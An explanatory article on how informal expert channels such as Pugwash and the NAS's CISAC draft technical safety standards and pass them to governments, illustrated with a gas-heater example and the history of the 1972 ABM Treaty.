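# Informal expert channels for drafting technical safety standards before governments adopt them

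## What an informal expert channel is and how its drafts become rules

An informal expert channel is a series of meetings in which technical experts, who do not act as official representatives, work on a rule or standard that governments might adopt. They write a draft standard, which is a technical rule (a definition, threshold, test or procedure) that has no official force yet. It gains that force only if a government adopts it by putting it into a law, treaty, guideline, licence or contract. Officials can refuse the draft or change it before adopting it.

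Informal expert channels existed before they had a name. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) recounts that scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957, and that the Nobel committee later credited those meetings with laying groundwork for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 drafted precautions for gene-splicing experiments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes more recent, recurring talks between American and Chinese experts on AI safety and military AI, some of which use simulations and tabletop exercises.

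### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are among non-officials only, and Track 1.5 talks mix non-officials with officials attending in a private capacity.

Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined "track two diplomacy" in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article titled "Foreign Policy According to Freud". He recalled in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) that most of the article dealt with the psychology of violent conflict. He defined the term there loosely, as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that rests on people's capacity to respond to goodwill and reason. In 1987 he narrowed the definition to helping official leaders by exploring solutions "out of the public view and without the requirements of formal negotiation". He added that track two could never substitute for official, track one diplomacy.

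A channel that drafts technical standards keeps the 1987 idea of exploring solutions in private but drops most of the psychology. The Middle East Quarterly review *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004) reports that two Palestinian and two Israeli participants in such talks distinguished "soft" talks, which acquaint people with each other's views, from "hard" talks, which help to start negotiations. Drafting a standard belongs in the "hard" category.

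In *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye (2007) studied unofficial dialogues on arms control and regional security in the Middle East and South Asia. She put more weight on getting influential people to think about security cooperatively than on diplomatic breakthroughs. By her standard, a dialogue that leaves its participants better informed but produces no text has succeeded, even though it has failed as a drafting channel.

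Track 1.5, the middle track, is the hardest to define. In June 2013 the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, took a delegation to Beijing for what USIP (2013) called a Track 1.5 dialogue. Its members included a former national security adviser, a former chief of naval operations and a group of Pentagon and State Department officials. Fraser also counts as Track 1.5 a meeting where non-officials attend under something close to instructions from their governments. A professor who holds no office may still present a ministry's position, and the other participants may not know it. According to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, participants range from people far outside official life to serving officials "acting in their private capacity", so no definition by type of participant works for every case.

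Still, the labels reflect a trade-off. USIP staff argue that officials who attend in a private capacity can go beyond their talking points and take ideas back to their agencies, while conversations without officials can be more open and more likely to get past an impasse. Talks can also move from one track to another. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended with a government-level agreement in 1993.

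### Where the informal channel stops and official bodies begin

In an official negotiation, negotiators carry instructions and speak for their states. NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological risks, places most United Nations negotiation in this category. Participants in an informal channel cannot commit anyone to anything. This is a weakness, but it also lets an expert suggest a compromise that her government has publicly rejected, without the suggestion counting as a concession by the government.

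A government advisory committee looks more like an informal channel, because it too can only advise. American law distinguishes the two by who created the group and who runs it. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an advisory committee as any panel, task force or similar group "established or utilized" to get advice for the president or a federal agency. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* requires that a statute or the president authorise such a committee, or that an agency head find on the record that it serves the public interest and publish a notice. The Code also provides that Congress and the public should know about a committee's membership, activities and cost, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy that informal channels depend on.

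Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What Policies Apply to Advisory Committees Established Within the Executive Branch?*, an outside group is "utilized", and so falls under the law, only when the president or an agency exercises "actual management or control" over its operation. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which would cover almost any group whose paper an official reads. So an agency may read an outside group's draft and can probably send somebody to listen. If the agency's officials start to set the agenda and run the meetings, the group may become a federal committee even if nobody planned it.

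Accredited standards bodies differ from informal channels in procedure. Croatia's national standards institute, HZN, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The two main international bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Under ISO/IEC procedures, consensus requires resolving substantial objections, and ISO/IEC (1994) required approval from 75 per cent of the national bodies that cast a vote before an International Standard could be published. An informal channel has no such rules unless its convener (the person or body that calls the meetings, picks the participants and keeps the text) writes some. Nobody has a right to attend, and people the convener leaves out cannot appeal.

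Strictly, then, a text from an informal channel is not yet a standard and fits better under "normative document", which HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* uses as the umbrella term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. This classification is a poor guide to the text's quality. ISO concedes in *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) that privately written standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose, though they lack the disciplines of the formal process.

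Unlike lobbyists, who seek a particular result for a client, participants in an informal channel are supposed to give their own technical judgement and to reach a text that experts from other countries or companies can also accept. The difference shrinks when the experts work for firms that the rule would bind.

Some groups fall between these categories. Suppose a ministry appoints twelve toxicologists, pays for their travel and gives them no instructions about what to conclude. The members speak for themselves, as they would in Track 2, but the government picked them. In the United States, such a group would normally count as an advisory committee even without instructions, because the legal test depends on who established it and for what purpose. No single statute settles the question for international groups. A practical test is who can change the text before the group releases it. If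 only the members can, the group works like an informal channel even though it is an official body.

Committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that often studies questions for the US government, are another kind of boundary case. The U.S. Code excludes them from its definition of an advisory committee and sets requirements for them in a separate section. An agency can therefore get expert advice from a group that is not one of its own committees but is still formal in the ordinary sense.

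### What a technical safety standard contains

An invented case shows the parts. Two neighbouring countries trade portable gas heaters, and people in both have died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Engineers and doctors from the two countries meet privately and write a draft:

- Scope: portable gas heaters that shops sell for indoor use.
- Definition: "indoor use" means use in a room with its doors and windows shut.
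- Threshold: carbon monoxide in the room stays below 30 parts per million.
- Test: a laboratory runs the heater at full power for two hours in a sealed 30-cubic-metre chamber and records the gas level every minute.
- Duty: the manufacturer tests one heater from each batch of 500 and holds back the batch if that heater fails.
- Review date: the two countries re-examine the threshold after three years.

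The items in the middle of this list have long been familiar to standards writers. ISO (1976) described a technical specification as a document that lays down characteristics such as levels of performance and safety, and that may include terminology and test methods. These parts depend on each other. A threshold barely works as a rule without a test, because a limit of 30 parts per million means something different after ten minutes than after two hours. The scope also has a gap, since a seller could avoid the whole document by printing "for outdoor use" on the box.

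The same wording can be voluntary or binding. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, according to teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), firms may choose whether to follow a standard but must follow a technical regulation. While the heater text remains a draft, its "duty" is a proposal for what a government should later require.

The draft also limits the gas without specifying the burner's design. A rule that required today's safest burner would exclude better ones developed later. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* asks member states to write regulations in terms of performance rather than design wherever appropriate.

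Standards writers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, in the wording of WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, which is for Americans who take part in international standards work. Engineers can measure carbon monoxide and doctors can estimate what it does to people, but how much risk is unacceptable is partly a judgement about cost and fairness, on which the experts have no special standing. Officials can therefore accept every measurement in the draft and still reasonably reject its figure of 30.

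### From draft to rule

The work runs through six stages: decide, convene, draft, test, transfer, and adopt or reject.

Anyone can start an informal channel. The heater engineers need no mandate, although a ministry can tell its own staff to stay away and some governments can stop private citizens too. The engineers cannot oblige either ministry to read the result. Whoever convenes the group has real power over the content by choosing who attends. Without manufacturers, the group may produce a test that no factory can run. If no doctors attend, it may settle on whatever limit the factories already meet.

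The participants control the wording during drafting, but their agreement binds nobody at home, and any of them can leave. The laboratories that test the draft have a different kind of authority, over facts. Suppose a laboratory in each country tests the same model of heater and they get readings of 24 and 37 parts per million, so the heater passes in one country and fails in the other. One laboratory had hung its sensor near the ceiling and the other had put it on the floor, because the draft did not mention sensors. The engineers then add a line to the draft. The laboratories have shown that the test was incomplete, but they have no say over what the limit should be.

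Transfer means passing the draft, or an idea in it, to officials who can act on it. USIP staff say this is usually done through confidential briefings and memos to officials, or through speeches, op-eds and interviews for the public. They recommend that influential participants pass it on. At this point the experts lose control of the text, and the officials don't have to reply. This step is easy to neglect. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking, because most of the ways such talks could do good depend on that connection.

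Only governments can adopt a draft. One ministry might raise the heater limit to 50 after manufacturers complain. The other might use incorporation by reference, in which a law names a privately written standard instead of copying it out. Both countries would then have adopted "the experts' draft" but would have different rules. A ministry can also reject only part of a draft, for example by dropping the threshold but keeping the test method for its own inspectors.

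### Why governments use these drafts, and why they distrust them

Governments often lack the expertise to draft technical standards themselves. Founders Pledge suggests that track two dialogue may act as a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outsiders work through technical problems and get further than official channels would alone. Such meetings can also build a pool of specialists from which governments later recruit. NTI says that leaders at the Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016, adopted many ideas from its Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear materials. NTI is judging its own work here, and since it says the dialogue began in 2014, the dialogue could have influenced only the later summits.

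Informal channels also give officials deniability. Officials can float an idea as what USIP calls a "trial balloon", see how foreign counterparts react, and drop it without having officially proposed it. Deniability also keeps a conversation going when official relations break down. According to NCAFP's *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, William Perry, a former US defense secretary, defined Track 2 as non-officials talking to fill the gap in the official dialogue.

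Informal groups can also move quickly, because they don't have to give public notice before they start or hold a vote of national bodies before they finish. This may save less time than it seems to, because an agency must still follow its own procedures to turn the draft into a binding rule, and objections that nobody raised in the private meetings can surface then.

The lack of a mandate is also a reason for distrust. A foreign government may mistake a well-connected expert's opinion for policy. Founders Pledge warns that badly run dialogues can bypass official diplomacy, and that states can use the meetings to collect intelligence or spread false claims about their capabilities. Fraser, drawing on the Canadian scholar Peter Jones, notes that officials can also co-opt an unofficial process, which then loses the independence that made it useful.

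Officials also worry about who wrote the text, because the people who understand a technology best often work for the companies that sell it. In the United States, this issue reached court when NSS Labs, a firm that tests security software, brought antitrust claims against AMTSO, an industry group that writes standards for such tests, and its member Symantec. AMTSO and Symantec invoked a 2004 statute that shields standards organisations from automatic antitrust liability (Contreras 2019). The statute protects only organisations whose procedures offer openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened and argued that the court should not dismiss the claims at that stage, because whether AMTSO met these requirements was an open question of fact. Any group in which AI developers' staff write standards for their own industry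 could face the same question if it claimed the statute's protection.

Federal agencies have also had to consider who writes standards and how. The White House budget office, OMB (2016), revised its policy on how agencies use privately developed standards. According to a summary by ASTM, a large American standards organisation, agencies should consider whether the process was open, balanced and consensus-based, and whether it gave people due process. They should also consider whether the standard is technically sound and whether its developers keep it up to date. A draft from a small private meeting can be technically sound but offer little evidence of openness or balance, in which case the agency has to do much of the consulting itself.

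## Deciding whether an informal channel can help

Private meetings of experts require money and goodwill, and a pointless one makes the next harder to arrange. A convener can check six conditions before inviting anyone. Meeting all six doesn't guarantee success, and a channel may still succeed when one is weak, but an outsider can look for signs of each.

The experts need a question they can answer without first settling the political dispute around it. If specialists from rival countries, asked separately, name the same measurement that would change their minds, that is a good sign. For the gas heaters, it might be a reading from a sealed chamber. But if one country's real aim is to keep the other's heaters out of its shops, better measurement won't help, because its engineers will find fault with any chamber used.

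An informal channel can help when the official one is blocked or short of technical knowledge. Officials may have stopped meeting, or they may keep putting off the technical items because nobody in the room understands them. If two ministries already exchange drafts and have their own laboratories, a private draft is mostly a nuisance. A government that dislikes the official draft can use the private one to stall.

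Each side also needs experts whose own government listens to them. Past service on an advisory board is a decent sign of this. A convener should worry equally about a delegation of brilliant people with no access to their government and one whose members can only read out an official position.

Someone in each government must be able to receive the result. The best evidence is that a named official responsible for the subject has agreed, before the meeting, to read the text afterwards. General encouragement from "the ministry" may mean that nobody has agreed to do anything.

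The governments and firms that would adopt the rule must be able to accept its drawbacks, which are not only financial. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. A rule can also weaken one side's position. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites the argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Adoption is more likely when the adopters already do most of what the rule would require, or have no real plans to do what it would forbid.

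Finally, there has to be enough time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may change during a single negotiation. Experts have time for several rounds of meetings if the products will look much the same in three years. But if the products will have changed by the second meeting, the channel needs a narrower question or shouldn't start.

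### The research behind the conditions

Most work on this subject goes back to Peter Haas, a political scientist who edited a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization* on epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for valid evidence, and views on what policy should follow. Haas argued that leaders who can't foresee the results of a choice turn to people who claim to know, and those people then shape how the leaders see the problem and even their own interests. On this account, experts have much less to offer when officials already know what they want, which is the reason to check the state of the official channel.

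Emanuel Adler's article on nuclear arms control, in the same issue, puts more weight on what happened inside one country. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control among themselves, the US government chose it as the basis for negotiating, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. If Adler is right, an international meeting comes fairly late in the process, and a convener whose experts haven't persuaded anybody at home is probably starting too early.

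Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that domestic political structure explains why the same experts succeed in one capital and fail in another. Outsiders struggled to reach the few people who held power in the Soviet Union, but a leader they convinced could impose the policy on everyone else. They had many more ways to reach policymakers in Washington, but faced opposition through most of them. His article *The paradox of state strength* (1995; online edition 2009) extends the argument past the Cold War. Advocates of disarmament had considerable success with Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 they could promote their views more freely but became less effective. A convener may therefore need one trusted adviser in one capital and a broad coalition in another. It is also worth asking which each capital requires in the current dialogues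 between American and Chinese AI experts.

Later work on Track 2 has dealt more with the participants. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones, who has run such talks, discusses the trade-off between access and independence. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) gives three reasons Cold War scientists succeeded: they raised an important subject at the right moment, built lasting networks, and looked for common interests. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study for donors that tests Evangelista's account, ends with a similar list: good connections, frequent and trusting contact, and a window of opportunity.

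Both lists come from studying the same successful case. A doctoral researcher who commented on Rani's study warned about choosing a case because it turned out well. Many failed dialogues may also have had good connections and frequent contact. The six conditions are best used to rule out hopeless channels, since nobody has shown that they predict which of the remaining channels will work.

### Limits on anti-ballistic missiles, 1964–1972

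An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming nuclear missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were each developing one. Some American scientists came to think that these defences would make both countries less safe.

They argued that interceptors would feed the arms race. Suppose a country believes that 200 of its warheads must get through to deter an attack, and its rival builds 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. The country's simplest response is to build 100 more warheads, and a cautious planner who can't tell how well the interceptors work will order more than that. They also argued that if both countries had interceptors, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. A hundred interceptors are of little use against 1,000 missiles, but if their owner first destroys 900 of those missiles on the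 ground, the interceptors might stop the remaining 100.

The scientists took this argument to the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of a statement against the arms race that Bertrand Russell read in London on 9 July 1955. According to Kraft and Sachse, in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, eleven scientists had signed it, nine of them Nobel Prize winners. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first conference in 1957. Participants attended as individuals and discussed many subjects, including a proposal for "black box" seismographs to monitor a nuclear test ban. Rani found that Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear policy at the time. The Soviet participants were less independent than the rules implied, because their government controlled who could attend and at first hoped to use the meetings for propaganda.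 The government's control had weakened by the time missile defence came up.

Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper to the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The paper was about the dangers of putting anti-ballistic missile systems around cities. Gell-Mann recalled that they showed it to the Soviet delegation first, out of courtesy. The conference gave him an audience he hadn't found in Washington, where his earlier report on the subject was so highly classified that, as he put it, very few people read it.

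The Soviet scientists were unimpressed by the American proposal to ban defences and leave offensive missiles for later. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash Committee, later said that his side had not even thought it necessary to analyse the proposal, and that Soviet citizens who remembered the Second World War would never accept it. His remarks appear in *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of a later meeting.

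Large conferences were a poor place to argue this out. A smaller Soviet-American study group had been forming since the early 1960s. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a note on the group's archive, Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, became chair in 1963, the Ford Foundation provided money, and the project continued until 1975. Rani, following Evangelista, thinks informal meetings outside the main conferences were crucial. Two Americans met the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, almost certainly Millionshchikov, before and after some of these meetings in 1964 and believed the meetings had made him more sympathetic.

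If so, the change had not reached the top Soviet leaders by June 1967. That month, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected their case and, according to McNamara, answered angrily that defence was moral and offence was immoral. In September, McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin ABM system, officially as protection against China.

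The private channel became more useful because the official one was stuck. In October, Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara about an invitation to Moscow. He understood that Kosygin had cleared the idea. He also understood that official talks probably couldn't start before the 1968 presidential election, but that scientists could begin at once. He admitted that his group couldn't be sure how its channel connected to the Soviet decision-makers. A note from the National Security Council (1967) called the Soviet acceptance a sign of interest that could also be a "fishing expedition". On 5 December the scientists met American arms control and State Department officials. Nearly all the scientists thought the most useful result would be bringing the Soviets into official talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967).

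The group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists the participants' posts. The Americans included Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the Soviet speakers, was deputy chief of the commission that ran the Soviet arms industry. Observers from the defence and foreign ministries, and a KGB colonel from the Academy of Sciences, sat at the back and said nothing.

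The two sides disagreed about facts as well as policy. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said that Soviet missile defences had prompted the United States to put several warheads on each missile. Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet engineer, replied that offensive missiles would get more accurate and reliable regardless of the other side's defences, though he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. Shchukin repeated that improving one's defences was perfectly moral, which was more or less what Kosygin had said at Glassboro.

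They came closer to agreeing on how to frame a deal. Wiesner had circulated a paper with four options: let the arms race continue, ban defences and freeze offensive weapons, ban defences and cut offensive weapons, or limit both together. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet foreign ministry, preferred the last. Several Soviet participants welcomed the Americans' willingness to discuss offence and defence together, which they had not heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov thought it was too early to raise any of this with his government. If he recommended it to a leader, he said, "he would be examined as if he were a student", and he didn't yet have the answers.

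Six months later Moscow agreed to official talks. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed them, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. By then the two sides' positions had almost reversed. Soviet negotiators proposed a separate agreement on ABM systems, and the Americans insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty together with a five-year freeze on offensive missile launchers. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

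This package closely resembles Wiesner's second option, with very low limits instead of a ban. But officials wrote the rule, and nobody had given them a draft treaty. Two groups of experts used the channel to argue over the idea, which Rani notes the Americans had already formed before they arrived at Pugwash.

| Condition | What happened in the ABM case | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Separable technical question | Scientists could argue about interceptors and warheads, but the Vietnam War took up the second day in Moscow | Partly |
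| Official channel blocked or short of knowledge | Kosygin had rejected the argument at Glassboro, and Doty heard that official talks would probably have to wait | Yes |
| Experts with standing on every side | Both delegations included people who advised their governments | Yes |
| An official able to receive the result | McNamara's side briefed the Americans; Soviet officials attended, but Doty didn't know who would act | Yes in Washington, unclear in Moscow |
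| Bearable compliance costs | By 1972 neither country had near-term plans for a defence against a full attack by the other | Yes, by 1972 |
| Enough time | Eight years passed between Udaipur and the treaty, and the United States began fielding multiple-warhead missiles in 1970 | Yes for defences, no for multiple warheads |

A political quarrel can take up much of a meeting, it seems, without making the technical question hopeless. Discussing Vietnam, Millionshchikov told the Americans that he personally couldn't imagine an arms agreement while one side pursued a course that might lead to a military confrontation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972, while the war was still going on.

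### Did the scientists change Soviet minds?

Kubbig credits Pugwash and the Doty group with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The physicist Frank von Hippel gave a similar account in 1989, naming Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the scientists who helped persuade their government. Soviet leaders rejected the argument in 1967, and within a few years their negotiators were proposing strict limits. These dates are consistent with both accounts, but several other things also changed in those years.

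Technical failure is the most serious rival explanation. If Soviet leaders had concluded that their interceptors would never work, they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty to limit them. American planners doubted the Soviet system. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes how the US Air Force assigned about a tenth of its long-range missiles to destroying Soviet defences, even though planners knew of countermeasures that would let warheads evade them. Soviet leaders' own view is less clear. Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely: all their advisers had given up on the technology, or some still had hopes for it. The scientists' warning about stability becomes crucial only in the second case.

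However, the two explanations overlap. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* recounts that a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues about these discussions in the 1980s. The committee recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was counterproductive, and also futile because simple countermeasures could defeat it. A Soviet adviser who told the leadership around 1970 that interceptors wouldn't work may have learned this from failed tests, from Ruina, or from both.

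The role of cost is harder to assess. A nationwide system would have been enormously expensive, and dropping it freed money for other weapons. But Doty told the Moscow meeting that the old argument against missile defence had proved inconclusive, and he listed the changing cost ratio between offence and defence as one of the things upsetting the balance. If experts still disagreed about cost in 1967, it can't easily explain by itself why the Soviet position changed soon afterwards.

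Approaching parity explains well why an agreement became possible when it did. In Moscow, Doty said that the United States had levelled off at roughly 2,200 missiles and bombers while the Soviet Union was expanding fast. He asked at what point the Soviet expansion would stop, and Millionshchikov answered that reductions were mainly a matter of confidence. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze suited it. Parity is a weaker explanation for why the two governments limited missile defences so tightly. Soviet worry about the American ABM programme is at least as plausible a motive for those limits as anything the scientists said.

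Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control success for its own sake, and once SALT began they could hear the case against missile defence from American officials. Nixon's officials, for their part, valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet nuclear threat, according to the National Security Archive's collection of documents on it.

The documents show that influence ran in both directions. In 1964 the Americans wanted to talk only about defences. In December 1967 Wiesner agreed that offence and defence had to be considered together, as the Soviets had long maintained, and Millionshchikov remarked with satisfaction that his American colleagues' views had shifted. Kubbig's account, in which the Soviets learned from the Americans, omits this Soviet influence on the Americans.

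Scientists probably made the argument familiar in Moscow some years before the negotiators needed it. The evidence that they decided the outcome is much weaker. Rani calls the case a big win but rates the evidence that participants swayed their government as only weakly positive, a tension one reader pointed out in the comments.

Most of the surviving evidence is American. Historians can read Doty's letters, the briefing notes and a long account of the December 1967 meeting, but an American note-taker wrote that account and misspelled Shchukin's name throughout. Rani found very little evidence that Soviet scientists appealed directly to their leaders, but in such a secretive system that doesn't prove they didn't. Soviet officials used the scientists' reasoning in public and with the Americans. They may have believed it, or chosen words that would please the other side.

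Memoirs fill some of the gap, but memoirists had reasons to remember the channel as important. Their memories can also be wrong. Gell-Mann counted Carl Kaysen, a former White House aide, as a third presenter of the 1964 paper, which other accounts credit to Ruina and Gell-Mann alone. Claims made at the time need the same care. In its July 1964 newsletter, Pugwash (1964) saw "little doubt" that its work had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations. Three years later Aleksandr Vinogradov, a Soviet geochemist, told the Moscow meeting that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Minutes of the Soviet leadership's discussions before and during SALT might show whether anyone there cited the scientists, but the case for the scientists' influence has so far been made without those minutes.

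## Choosing the convener, the participants and the rules of the meeting

Paul Doty and Jerome Wiesner, who argued about missile defence in Moscow in 1967, later sat on the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences created in 1980 for the same kind of talks. CISAC has met Soviet and then Russian scientists since 1981 and Chinese scientists since 1988, and it began meeting Indian experts about ten years later. According to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*, the American and Soviet governments were not talking to each other about these subjects when CISAC began. CISAC has had to make most of the choices that a new convener faces, and some of them are easy to trace because participants kept diaries and minutes.

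Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to advise people who organise unofficial meetings on catastrophic risks from AI between experts from American and Chinese institutions. They hoped such meetings would spread understanding of AI safety among people who can act on it and help prepare for formal cooperation.

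Little research existed on meetings of this kind, so the authors drew their advice from other sources. They looked, without a systematic search, for past events where experts from different countries had discussed a dangerous technology, and chose Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also read handbooks by people who run Track 2 talks, which mostly deal with violent conflict. For the rest they relied on their own knowledge of AI policy, and they acknowledge that they have limited experience of these meetings. They did not compare meetings that followed the advice with meetings that didn't.

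### The convener and the money

An academy of sciences can lend a meeting its scientific reputation, and it has a staff that outlasts any one project and, usually, a sister academy abroad. CISAC had an obvious Soviet partner, but finding a Chinese one was harder. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) recounts that the Chinese Academy of Sciences at first thought itself the wrong partner for talks about nuclear weapons because it was a civilian body. Wolfgang Panofsky, the Stanford physicist who chaired CISAC, needed help from T. D. Lee, a Chinese-American Nobel laureate. Lee knew Zhu Guangya, a leader of the Chinese weapons programme, and arranged a lunch. A matching Chinese group did not exist until 1991.

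A think tank can move faster and hire people for one narrow question, but it may have published strong opinions about the other country, and that country's officials will have read them. A company knows its own technology better than any outsider and can lend engineers and laboratories, but its competitors will search the draft for clauses that favour it. In the gas heater case, a manufacturer would be a valuable participant but a poor convener. Foundations have money and can wait for results, but few have the technical staff to run a drafting group, so they usually do better to pay another organisation to convene it.

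Who funds the meeting affects who will trust the result. Guest and colleagues cite research suggesting that Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because Cyrus Eaton, who paid for much of it, had a reputation for favouring communism. They recommend funders with no strong tie to a political party and no reputation as hawks or doves towards any country represented.

When Panofsky introduced CISAC to Chinese scientists in Beijing in May 1988, they first asked where its budget came from. He said that it came entirely from private foundations and accumulated general funds. One Chinese speaker said that his side would need government money and would then no longer be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky replied that informal talks were still worth having. The National Academy of Sciences now describes CISAC's sponsors as both public and private.

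The convener should, at a minimum, tell people who is funding the meeting before they accept the invitation, and print the funder's name on any text that comes out of it. This may put off a few participants. But if the funder's name comes out later, opponents can use it to dismiss the draft without discussing the test or threshold it proposes.

### Who sits at the table

Large meetings are good for introductions, but a dozen people can go through a draft line by line more easily than thirty can. About thirty people attended the May 1988 meeting, including designers of China's nuclear weapons, and much of the discussion stayed general. Panofsky's only American companion was an undergraduate he had recruited to take notes. In October, CISAC returned with six members and its staff director, and the Chinese side sent six people and an interpreter. The first day went into more technical depth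 than the May meeting had, though group size was not the only change, since the Chinese had prepared papers this time.

Guest and colleagues suggest that a deadlocked group hand the difficult question to a few of its members. In an example they borrow from Peter Jones, Indian and Pakistani submariners, having served in the same sort of vessel, might make progress where a broader group is stuck.

The argument for including only technical experts is that technical questions more often have right answers, which rivals can look for together. Panofsky's own experience is a reason not to expect too much from this. In 1959 he led the American side in official technical talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space. He recalled that whenever the scientists disagreed, the Soviets thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, which matched their governments' interests. Scientists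 in an informal channel would have more freedom than those official delegates, but they would still care about their own countries.

CISAC has always mixed scientists with people who know government. Its sixteen members in 1988 included a former chief of staff of the US Air Force and several former presidential science advisers. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* now lists 28 people, some of whom are consultants or past members. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START nuclear treaty, is vice chair. The others include virologists, space specialists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

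Former officials know what a ministry can accept and whom to call, but their knowledge goes out of date. The National Academy of Sciences minutes of an April 1986 meeting with the Soviets record that the Soviet chair asked Spurgeon Keeny, as a former negotiator, for his opinion on chemical weapons. Keeny began by saying that he was not current on the negotiations.

Deciding whether to admit serving officials as observers is harder, because their presence brings the closer access of Track 1.5 but loses some of the frankness of Track 2. CISAC instead met officials before and after the talks. In September 1988, when its delegation spent a day at the Academy preparing for the Beijing talks, State Department staff briefed them on how China made arms control policy. Panofsky had already told the American ambassador, Winston Lord, about the May meeting. In October, Lord warned him that the Chinese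 might fill the time with formal presentations to avoid a discussion, and advised chairing the meeting so that they couldn't.

The Chinese side had no such separation. Everyone in its group worked for the government. One member, Hu Side, later wrote that they reported every night to Zhu, who did not attend the talks, and that Zhu suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky gave Zhu a summary of the talks and noted in his diary that Zhu didn't seem interested in any detail.

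For choosing individuals, the IAPS authors adapted a list from Track 2 practitioners. They want people who:

- understand how hard the problem is and want to solve it
- keep to the rules of the meeting
- will look beyond official positions
- have connections to the groups the meeting should influence
- get on well with others and seem honest to them.

This list was written for a dialogue. A drafting channel also needs at least one person who has written a test procedure or a technical regulation.

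They also advise inviting people with a range of opinions about the other country, because a group made up entirely of doves will have trouble persuading hawks at home. Experts from third countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. For AI, though, most of these experts would come from American allies, so Chinese participants might reasonably feel outnumbered. Besides the United States and China, the ten countries that had produced the most AI research were all clearly American allies except India.

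### One meeting or a series

A single meeting may be enough when a text already exists and only a few items are open. Otherwise a convener should plan for several. After the October 1988 talks, Michael May, a weapons designer on the American side, noted that the Chinese had not been ready to discuss numbers in detail. This didn't surprise him, because such discussions usually follow a few preliminary meetings. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) counts 30 meetings with the Soviet and Russian group since January 1982. A funding notice on the trade site CBRNE Central allowed for at most three dialogues a year with the Russian and Chinese groups together.

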